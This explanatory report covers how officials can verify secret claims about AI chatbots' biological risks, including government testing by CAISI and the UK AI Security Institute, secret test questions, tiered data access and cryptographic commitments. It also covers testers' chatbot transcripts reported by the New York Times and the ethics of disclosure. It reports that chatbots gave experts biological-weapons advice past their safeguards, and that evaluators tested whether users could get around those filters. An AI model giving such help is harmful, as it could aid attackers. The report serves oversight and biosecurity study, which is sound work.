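The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations.

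That is enough access to test a developer's claim about biology from scratch, but the announcement contains no biological results, so the public can't tell how many of the evaluations covered biology or what they found. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST wrote only that the agreements "support" such testing. Neither statement establishes that a classified test of a model's biological abilities has taken place. Such a test would have an advantage, because cleared evaluators could compare a model's advice with secret records of old weapons programmes.

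Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has told the public more. Rishi Sunak, who created it as prime minister, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reports that the institute's first results, published in May 2024, identified the five models only by colour. Readers learned something about the technology but couldn't hold any company to account.

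In 2025 the institute repeatedly tested the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent. The law firm Burges Salmon writes that OpenAI gave the institute deep, non-public access, including to "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse requests. The institute and CAISI also tested successive versions of the filters on two of Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic changed the filters' design in response. These tests mainly checked whether a user could get past the safeguards. An official worried about uplift also needs to know whether the answers the safeguards block would help anybody.

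Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that, in a study by AISI, models made non-experts almost five times as likely as people with only the internet to write a workable plan for a difficult virology task. AISI checked the plans in a laboratory. It also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that models were better than PhD-level experts at working out why an experiment had failed.

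A minister who wants to quote the fivefold figure should ask for the two rates behind it, because rises from 1% to 5% and from 15% to 75% are both fivefold. The figure concerns written plans, so it doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues' trial of laboratory work. The AI Security Institute says its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods, so outside scientists can't fully check that work.

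The British government's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, describes the new AI Biosecurity Lab as an independent non-profit that will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, so the lab may not do this checking. The AI Security Institute still tests developers' models before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

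### Contracted experts and scientific panels

Developers also hire outside biologists. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) describes a small group of biosecurity experts who test products for AI companies. These experts can judge whether a model answers their own questions correctly, but they usually see one version of it for a limited time and can share only what their contracts allow.

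A standing scientific body has more freedom to publish. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for a study of AI and biosecurity, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published it in 2025 as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. An official can use a study like this to check whether a briefer's general claim fits the science, but such studies are too slow and too broad to check one company's transcript from last month.

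A panel can also read secret material if given access, as the NSABB did with the bird-flu papers. The board published its split vote, so officials who never saw the methods still learned that a third of the members found one paper dangerous. Officials can't learn about that kind of disagreement from a single expert's verdict.

| Checker | What it sees | What it can vouch for | What it publishes |
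|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | What a model can do | The number of evaluations and some findings, mostly on computer security |
| AI Security Institute | Similar models, plus its own laboratory studies | What a model can do, how well safeguards hold, and how much novices gain | General findings and effect sizes, without full methods |
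| Contracted expert | Answers to her own questions | Whether the advice is correct | Whatever the contract permits |
| Scientific panel | Published research, and secret material if someone shares it | Whether a claim fits the wider evidence | A full report, sometimes with dissents |

### A test with secret questions

A checker can use an existing test instead of inventing one for each model. Researchers at SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and other groups built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. They published the method and the scores but kept the questions private, sharing them with developers and researchers on request. Keeping the questions private limits the information hazard and keeps the answers off the internet, where a model might learn them in training and score well from memory.

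Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model taking the test has to mark every true statement and no false one. This makes scores look low, because someone who judges each of five statements correctly 75% of the time gets the whole question right only 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

When the researchers introduced the test in April 2025, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Developers have since replaced o3 several times, but later reports still use these scores as a baseline.

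In November 2026, the developer of a model called Beam ran it on the 107 text-only questions in a 279-question version of the test, leaving out the 172 that need images. Experts had scored 21.1% on the text-only questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places Beam among the highest-scoring models, but warns that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

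Beam's developer ran the test on its own model. Because others have the same questions, CAISI or the AI Security Institute could rerun the test and compare the scores. That would expose a false score but not a flaw in the questions, which would mislead both testers in the same way.

Most outsiders can't check for such flaws, so they have to trust the people who wrote the questions, some of whom have strong views. Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that he and his colleagues expected an alarming breakthrough in AI and biology and possibly "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year". He may be right, and alarm doesn't make a question bad, but an official could ask a virologist with no stake in the debate to read a random sample of the questions in private and report how many were sound.

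### Microsoft's three tiers

Secret questions let outsiders compare results, but scientists who want to reproduce a study also need its data and software. In October 2025 *Science* published a paper by Microsoft researchers and others on a weakness in synthesis screening. The team had found the weakness two years earlier, while preparing for a workshop in Seattle. According to The Tech (2025), the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council brought a copy of their first paper to the workshop and told them they probably shouldn't distribute it.

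The researchers kept the flaw quiet until there was a fix, as is the practice in computer security. Bruce Wittmann, one of the Microsoft scientists, said on a Microsoft podcast that the major screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. The team then tested the fix more widely and told DNA companies worldwide around July 2024. Deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and two years, by Wittmann's account.

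Governments and experts had given the team contradictory advice. Some wanted everything published so that others could build defences, and some wanted the details kept back. When the researchers submitted the paper without its most sensitive parts, the journal's reviewers asked for them. The team eventually published more than it had put in its draft of December 2024 and divided the rest into three tiers:

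- the data the team had used to test the screening systems
- the same data with the result for each item
- the software that produced the data

The team sorted the material by how much each item would help an attacker beyond what public tools already allow.

Microsoft doesn't decide who may see the restricted tiers. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the material and runs the system, which works as follows, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* and the podcast:

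1. A researcher applies to IBBIS with her identity, her employer and her reason for wanting the material.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the application. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that most people with a recognisable institution and a good reason should get in.
3. An approved applicant signs an agreement for the tier she needs, including a promise not to pass the material on.
4. A rejected applicant receives the reasons and can challenge them.

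IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this indefinitely.

This is roughly the mechanism that officials failed to find for the bird-flu papers in the winter of 2011–12. Microsoft's problem was easier because its team had a fix in place before publishing, held data and software rather than an altered virus, and had money and nearly two years. Still, the arrangement shows that a leading journal will accept a paper with restricted parts. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first to formally endorse a tiered system.

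The main advantage for an official is that she can ask a scientist she trusts to apply for access, and the briefer can't choose or veto that person. But the committee only vets the people who apply. Checking the finding requires someone with access to repeat the work, so she should also ask how many applicants IBBIS has approved and whether any of them got the same result.

Government scientists have tested part of this work. Microsoft's original study was done on computers. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, by Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, reports laboratory tests at NIST that used harmless stand-ins. Three of the eleven authors, including Wittmann, had worked on the original project. They could explain exactly what they had done, which helps a laboratory set up a fair test, but their involvement means the official can't treat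 the result as a fully independent check.

Others want managed access for the AI tools themselves. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends matching the level of access to a tool's risk and applying the same published criteria to every applicant. These controls work only while a restricted tool is hard to recreate. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published a test of whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological tools from limited published information. If they can, anyone who withholds a tool's software will also have to consider how much detail to include in the paper describing it.

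### Fingerprints for secret files

A checker has to know that they are reading the file the briefer described. A cryptographic commitment prevents a company from briefing an official about one transcript and later showing the checker a cleaned-up one.

Robert Hooke used an early version of this method in 1676. He had found the law that governs springs but wasn't ready to publish it, so he took a Latin sentence that stated it and printed the letters in alphabetical order. Two years later he revealed the sentence, and readers could check that the letters matched, which showed that he had the idea in 1676.

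Modern software does the same for a file of any length:

1. The briefer saves the transcript and adds a long random number to the end.
2. He runs the file through a public formula called a hash function. It produces a short string of characters, the file's fingerprint.
3. He gives the official the fingerprint at the briefing, or publishes it with the date. He keeps the file secret.
4. Later he shows the complete file to the checker, who runs the same formula and compares the fingerprints.

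If the briefer has changed even a comma, the fingerprints will differ completely. With a good formula, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint or to create a second file with the same fingerprint.

The random number stops people from guessing short secrets. If a company commits to a test score between 0 and 100 without adding a random number, anyone can compute the fingerprints of all 101 possible scores and see which one matches.

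A matching fingerprint proves that the file existed when the briefer published the fingerprint and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the contents are true, because an invented transcript can be fingerprinted too. If Casagrande had published a fingerprint before his White House meeting in 2023, the official could later have confirmed that his record predated the meeting, but she would have needed the developer's logs to confirm which chatbot had written it.

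A file's cryptographic fingerprint doesn't prove that the file is complete. A briefer could run ten tests, publish ten fingerprints and later reveal only the most alarming file. An official can prevent this by asking for one fingerprint that covers the whole test log. Better still, the tester can commit to a plan before the test starts, including the questions, the number of attempts and the score that would count as dangerous. The checker can then see whether anyone changed that score after seeing the results.

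Cryptography can also let people use a secret list without reading it. SecureDNA, a screening project that began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, compares a customer's DNA order with a database of hazards while both stay encrypted. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that this protects the customer's designs and prevents anyone from mining the database for dangerous sequences. But someone still had to decide what belonged in the database, and the encryption provides no check on whether those decisions were right.

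### Contracts, pay and a small pool of experts

An independent test doesn't help an official much if someone else decides whether the official hears the result. Confidentiality agreements like David Relman's can stop a tester from naming the product or answering follow-up questions. They also let a company choose which findings to release. If a danger is real and each of five testers independently has a 20% chance of missing it, the company that hired them has a 67% chance of getting at least one reassuring report, which it could publish while withholding the others. An official should therefore ask two questions that can be answered without revealing any biology: how many people tested the model, and whether each was free to publish a conclusion without the developer's approval.

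Government testing has a similar gap. CBS News reported that the White House's framework lets both sides keep a test secret, so outsiders can infer very little from a lack of bad news about a model.

Contracted experts also depend on developers for money. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and three other economists. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. Because the economists made several changes at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in how auditors were paid.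 All of the changes would suit AI testing, though. Developers could pay into a common fund, and someone else could pick the testers.

Experts paid to consult for AI companies sometimes still criticise chatbots publicly. Some did so in the New York Times in 2026, and one compared the safeguards to a "flimsy wooden fence", as SFist reported. But readers heard only from the experts who were willing to speak.

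The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang led the Scale AI study of novices and joined OpenAI that June, according to Hindustan Times. Steph Guerra built up the US government's capacity to test AI models for security risks at NIST before moving to RAND, she explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, now leads international affairs at Anthropic and praised the government's new biosecurity lab in that role, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026).

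None of these moves is improper, and people who have worked on both sides often understand the evidence best. But a checker who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be gentle with it. A small field also weakens the assumption behind the 75%. If the briefer and the checker trained together, use the same test and read the same colleagues' papers, they will tend to make the same mistakes. An official could add a virologist who has never worked on AI. The virologist might need help questioning a chatbot properly, but would recognize a bad protocol and would probably make different mistakes from the other two.

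### When the checker works for the official

Government testers don't need a developer's money, but they answer to superiors. CAISI works under the direction of the commerce secretary, and NIST describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. Its agreements are meant to encourage voluntary improvements and to help the government follow international competition in AI. A tester in that position could feel pressure to avoid a finding that would delay an American product. The AI Security Institute is part of a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and it relies on their cooperation for access to unreleased models. There is no public evidence that either body has changed a biological finding for such reasons, but outsiders who can't see the findings couldn't easily detect a change.

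Pressure on a checker affects his two possible verdicts differently. Suppose a checker who is reluctant to cause trouble confirms only 30% of real dangers and 3% of false ones. If he confirms a danger, the official's estimate that it is real should rise from 27% to 79%. If he reports finding nothing, her estimate should fall only to 21%, compared with 8% after the same report from the original checker. Pressure to find a danger has the opposite effect. If a checker confirms 95% of real dangers and 60% of false ones, his confirmation should raise her estimate only to 37%.

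The official may not know which way her government leans, and she may be the source of the pressure. She can reduce the problem by asking the checker to write down his verdict before he learns what she wants to do, and by letting him send the same verdict to legislators from both parties. She can also ask for a second opinion from abroad. According to The Star, in April 2026 the AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the company announced the model. If a foreign checker as accurate as the first one in the example runs a separate test and also confirms the danger, her estimate rises from 75% to 96%.

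## Going public after private warnings

A tester can brief officials, report a fault to the developer and have an independent biologist confirm it, and still see little or no change. Officials may lack the staff or the will to act. The developer may do too little. David Relman thought the safeguards that followed his tests were insufficient. A senator may agree with the tester but need public support, which she can't win with evidence from a closed meeting. In each case the tester has a reason to go public, but he can't take back anything he publishes.

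### What a tester gains by waiting

Suppose a tester finds a fault in a chatbot's safeguards. She guesses that publishing the finding would save 6 lives on average by improving defences, but would also lead to 10 deaths if the fault were still open, or 1 if the developer had fixed it. The fault is still open, so by her estimate publishing today would result in a net loss of 4 lives.

She thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer will close the fault if she reports it privately and waits three months. If the developer closes it, she can publish and save a net 4 lives, after subtracting one life lost to the delay. If the fault is still open, she says nothing, and no lives are gained or lost. Waiting therefore saves a net 2.4 lives on average, while publishing at once would lose 4.

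The other 40% of cases are harder because a developer that ignores a private report is the one that most needs public pressure, but an unrepaired fault is also the most dangerous kind to describe. Google's software security researchers usually give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details. A chatbot tester could set the same deadline. When it passes, she could name the company and announce that it has left a serious biological fault unrepaired for 90 days, but give the details only to officials.

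Relman couldn't have done that, because his confidentiality agreement stopped him from naming the chatbot. A deadline also achieves little with a model that anyone can download, since the developer can't fix copies people already have.

### How the transcripts reached the New York Times

The warnings in the April 2026 New York Times article came from people who had already tried private channels. Relman had reported to the company that hired him. Kevin Esvelt had warned lawmakers for years, helped prepare the 2023 White House demonstration, and consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. Meanwhile, federal budget requests for biodefence had shrunk by nearly half in a year, according to The Star's reprint of the article.

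Over several months, some of the experts whom AI companies hire to look for catastrophic risks gave the newspaper more than a dozen chatbot conversations. Esvelt withheld chats that he thought too dangerous to share even with reporters, and Relman asked the newspaper to leave out the specifics of his.

The reporters then asked the chatbots some questions themselves. They showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, and asked the companies and the White House to respond. This was more checking than most audiences for a private demonstration get. In the article, the reporters give the experts' opinions of the chats but don't say whether any expert thought the newspaper should publish.

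Esvelt and other scientists feared that news coverage could guide attackers, but hoped it would push developers to improve their safeguards. Esvelt thought a company can't fix a weakness until an expert points it out. He publicised some dangerous material to get the industry to restrict a much wider range of biological information to approved users.

The newspaper disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright. That lawsuit and Esvelt's consulting are good reasons to consider what the seven outsiders thought, though neither makes a transcript false.

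### What the companies and the experts concluded

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all replied that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. OpenAI said one example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Google said its own biologists had judged that its chats, which came from an earlier model, contained public and harmless information.

Google also said that its newest models would refuse the "more serious" requests, including one for a virus protocol. The two replies don't contradict each other, since a company may refuse a harmless question out of caution, but the refusal is only worth advertising if the old answer carried some risk. The article cites a report that Google's latest model was worse than its leading rivals at refusing high-risk biological questions.

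The experts were more worried than the companies, though they did not all worry about the same people. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who once worked in one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought the chats about logistics could help skilled biologists refine a plan. The scientist who had obtained the virus protocol conceded that it was partly wrong but said it could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions. The virologist Gustavo Palacios worried about experienced people rather than amateurs.

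These judgements are compatible if the chats would help a trained biologist but do little for a beginner. The companies did not distinguish between the two groups in their replies. The newspaper also did not say how many of the seven thought the chats would help an attacker, so readers can't tell whether the rest agreed with the quoted experts.

### Whether readers needed the details

The newspaper described several of the chats in a sentence or two each. It printed no protocol, but for some chats it gave the kind of method or target the chatbot had discussed. Readers can learn almost no technique from these descriptions, so the data hazard is small. But the descriptions still carry idea and attention hazards, because they show which suggestions impressed an expert.

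The article mainly claimed that chatbots sold to the public still give answers that their makers say they should refuse, and that some of those answers would help an attacker. To support this, the newspaper needed the companies' names, the dates, the number of attempts and refusals, and the experts' verdicts. To use invented figures, it could have reported that a given model answered six of ten requests that its maker's policy forbids, and that five of seven experts thought the answers would help a trained biologist. A legislator could do more with that information than with a description of any one plot.

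An editor could answer that if the article gave only numbers, readers would have just one side's word against the other's. The companies said the material was harmless, and an example gives readers some idea of what they were calling harmless. That is a fair defence of printing some of the material, but a weaker one of printing methods, since few readers could judge whether a method would work. Relman's story opened the article and was probably its most memorable part, even though he had removed the name and the specifics.

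Other outlets soon copied the details. The Israeli site Ynetnews repeated several of them in *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. The MIT Media Lab, where Esvelt works, reposted the passage about him from Dance's article, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. If the newspaper's editors had decided a week later to remove the details, they could have edited only their own page.

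### The milk paper of 2005

A 2005 paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled what would happen if terrorists put a toxin into the American milk supply. According to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, Wein had discussed the paper in the autumn of 2004 with officials from the health department, the White House and the Department of Homeland Security, and with the dairy industry. A health official then asked for a copy. Wein sent it, heard nothing and assumed that nobody objected.

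*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted the paper in April 2005 and gave reporters advance copies. Some reporters called the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for comment, and the FDA alerted the health department, according to a news report headed *Feds*. On 27 May, days before the planned publication date, Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the department, asked the journal to stop publication. He called the paper a "road map for terrorists". ScienceNow's *HHS Asks PNAS to Pull Bioterrorism Paper* described the request as unprecedented.

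The journal held the paper back while the Academy met officials on 7 June. It published the paper at the end of the month without substantive changes, as BioEd Online's *Bioterror paper gets online* reports. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, argued that anything in the paper useful to a terrorist was already on the web. He added that many of the government's food safety guidelines were voluntary, so alerting the public and the states could get more companies to follow them. The health department still disagreed, and its spokesman pointed out that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with the consequences.

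The dairy industry thought the warning was both unnecessary and dangerous. In the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association wrote that the FDA had raised this threat with the industry in 2002, and that companies had been quietly tightening security since. He feared copycats, and he feared that frightened customers would stop buying milk. Officials should give less weight to the second fear, because it is commercial.

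Secrecy had also made the paper worse. Detlefsen wrote that the studies of how processing affects the toxin in milk were not public, so Wein had relied on research into other foods. The Academy learned only at the June meeting that processors had made improvements, so the country might be safer than the paper estimated. Milton Leitenberg, who elsewhere criticised exaggerated official warnings, attacked several of Wein's other assumptions, including how easily terrorists could get the toxin. If officials had answered Wein in 2004, they could have corrected the estimate before publication.

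The late objection probably also drew more readers to the paper. Wein had described the scenario in a New York Times essay that May, and Detlefsen counted coverage in more than 500 newspapers. Nobody is known to have tried such an attack since, but that is weak evidence about whether the decision was right, because such attacks were already very rare before 2005.

### The warning about mirror life

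Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed forms, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants, and said that nobody should make them without strong evidence that they would be safe.

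The group took its argument to other scientists first. It brought in specialists in immunology, ecology and plant disease, as well as researchers who had hoped to build mirror cells. Several members were sceptical at first. Relman and Esvelt were among the authors.

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria published both the idea and their main reasoning in a technical report of about 300 pages. This was less risky than publishing a chatbot transcript would be, because they thought that making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. It was also more useful, because they wanted researchers and funders to give up a line of work, and those people had to know what it was and why it was dangerous. Private warnings to a few governments would not have reached a laboratory that planned to start the work the following year.

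The first official responses were reviews and advice, not laws. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss which research should stop. These were modest steps, but a ban was not urgent if the danger was ten years away.

The two cases suggest that anyone holding a transcript should consider who has to change their behaviour. For mirror life, thousands of scientists and their funders had to change. A fault in one chatbot requires action from a single company, and a missing law requires action from a legislature, which can act on a summary.

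### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten scientists hold the same dangerous finding, and publishing it would be a mistake. Each thinks it over honestly and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

*1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁰ ≈ 65%*

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Even when nobody is selfish or reckless, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about publishing, and in a large group that person has probably overestimated the benefit.

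| Each person's chance of wrongly publishing | 1 person | 5 people | 10 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

To lower the group's risk to 10%, each of the ten members would have to cut their chance of error from 10% to about 1%.

Bostrom and colleagues model each person's estimate of the value of publishing as the true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, each person has a 16% chance of estimating a positive value. With four people, the chance that at least one mistakenly publishes is about 50%.

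"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that each person ask what she would believe about the value of publishing if everyone else had decided against it, because her choice makes a difference only in that case. In one version of the paper's model, a person acting alone should publish if she estimates that value to be above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 when two people can each decide to publish, and to 1 when four can.

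"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction. He resolved to tell no one, and guessed correctly that others had found the same thing. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to the paper, set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Historians usually give more credit to a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in 1940. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. He had told only colleagues, so the curse can apply to a private briefing as well as to a newspaper article.

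The 2026 testers only partly fit the model. Each held his own transcripts, so no single person could release everything, and the newspaper's editors also had to agree. The testers also work in a small field and read the same research, so they may make the same mistakes. If ten people always make the same mistake, the risk falls from 65% back to 10%. But anyone can question a publicly sold chatbot, so far more than ten people could publish a new transcript.

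### When the same reasoning silences a needed warning

A tester who learns about the curse may decide never to speak unless everyone agrees. Suppose publishing would be right, and each of the ten scientists has an 80% chance of recognizing that.

| Rule | Chance of publishing when it is a mistake | Chance of publishing when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person may publish | 65% | Almost 100% |
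| At least six of the ten must agree | Less than 0.02% | 97% |
| All ten must agree | Almost 0% | 11% |

Requiring unanimity would suppress a needed warning about nine times in ten. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this danger, and treat a lone veto as the reverse of the error of acting alone. They propose a principle of conformity, under which people become less likely to act alone or to block others alone, until the group publishes about as often as it should. A majority vote comes close to that in the example, though it would do much worse if the ten people tended to make the same mistakes.

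A confidentiality agreement can let one company block publication of a finding. The model assumes that everyone is acting for the common good, but a developer that would be embarrassed by a transcript also has its own reputation to protect. A tester should listen to the company's technical objections but shouldn't count its opposition as a disinterested vote. The same applies to a colleague who hopes to become famous by publishing first.

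Voting is hard when people don't know who else has the finding, and asking around may spread the finding. Bostrom and colleagues note that sharing the information may itself be the act in dispute. A tester can avoid much of this problem by asking about the decision without showing the evidence. For example, she could tell five biologists, without giving them the transcript, that a major company's chatbot had given correct help with a dangerous pathogen and that the company had not fixed it after three months. She could then ask them whether the public should know.

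The mirror-life group deliberated at length and published together. In 2005 the National Academy of Sciences heard the government's objections to a paper before its council decided whether to publish it. Both processes reduce the unilateralist's curse, the risk that one person goes public when most of their peers would not, better than a scientist deciding alone to call a reporter. But they took time that a tester with an urgent finding may not have.

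### The June 2026 appeal to Congress

On 4 June 2026, about two months after the newspaper article, the heads of several AI companies made a public appeal in a letter that contained no transcripts. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, organised the letter with the Institute for Progress and reproduces it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Relman and Esvelt also signed, and NSCEB (2026), a national commission on biotechnology, counted 69 names in total.

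The signatories asked Congress to require synthesis screening by every company that sells made-to-order DNA or RNA, and to extend the requirement to the machines that print it. Sellers would also have to keep records so that investigators could trace an order that got past screening. They called the evidence about AI's present effect on biological threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI.

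The campaigners' restraint in their letter widened their support. Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that most research on the risks of open models was too weak to show added danger, signed alongside the AI executives. People sceptical of the AI risk can support screening because it would also stop attackers who never used a chatbot. Leaders of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, two companies the law would regulate, signed too. The letter is evidence that campaigners can build a broad coalition without publishing dangerous answers.

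The appeal to Congress is weaker evidence that the executives believe their own warnings, because they were asking for regulation of another industry. Screening would cost an AI company very little. They may have offered elsewhere to accept greater burdens on their own companies. Infox.ru's *Создатели ИИ обратились к Конгрессу с просьбой о защите от биологических угроз* (2026), a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that Altman met administration officials and lawmakers the day before the appeal to discuss an OpenAI proposal for stricter rules on AI developers.

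### What changed in policy, and why

Several biosecurity measures moved forward after the article, which makes it tempting to give the testers the credit. The dates do not support that.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | President Trump orders new policies on risky biological research and DNA screening |
| 29 January 2026 | Senator Tom Cotton introduces a bill to make screening mandatory |
| April 2026 | The New York Times publishes its article on the transcripts |
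| 4 June 2026 | AI executives and scientists appeal to Congress |
| 20 July 2026 | The White House approves a policy on high-risk biological research |
| 5 November 2026 | The White House issues its screening policy |

Cotton's bill came more than two months before the article, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* traces government guidance on screening back to 2010. The July policy carries out Trump's 2025 order, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and the November policy does too. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the July policy also covers AI. The transcripts might have influenced the AI provisions,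 but officials had been hearing about the danger since 2023.

The article could still have sped things up. Mint's *Top AI CEOs Call for Law Protecting Against Biological Weapons* described the letter as adding to growing pressure on lawmakers, and the transcripts may have been part of that pressure, but the signatories didn't mention the transcripts. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Fortune that the letter was a chance to show lawmakers that AI companies and DNA sellers shared the concern. Fortune also dated the newspaper's report to June, the same month as the letter, which makes the two look more closely connected than they were.

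Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum behind screening to bipartisan agreement on national security, industry support and a series of biosecurity incidents. With this many other causes, a historian would need specific evidence to credit the article, such as a signatory who joined because of it or a clause that a Senate office added after reading it.

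The measures also differ from what the scientists in the article wanted. Esvelt asked AI companies to restrict more biological information, while the bill and the November policy mainly regulate DNA sales. If the transcripts did help, they helped a related effort that already had a bill, sponsors and a willing industry.

Congress had still not passed a law by mid-November. The White House policy will require federally funded researchers to buy only from certified suppliers, and comes fully into force in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy doesn't bind privately funded buyers and that a later administration could revise it. The signatories had asked Congress to act in its current session, but NTI now hopes for a law early in the next Congress. California lawmakers have their own bill, but one of the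 signatories argues in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* for a single federal standard, because state rules would be easy to avoid.

Under the November policy, NIST will test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them, and will have to decide how much of the results to publish. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. It also wants disclosures to leave an attacker unsure which suppliers might let an order through. NIST could meet both aims by publishing the overall pass rate every year and giving the names of failing suppliers only to regulators and the congressional committees that oversee them. A supplier that failed twice would have to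 explain itself to people who can penalise it, and an attacker reading the annual figure would learn only that some suppliers had failed.
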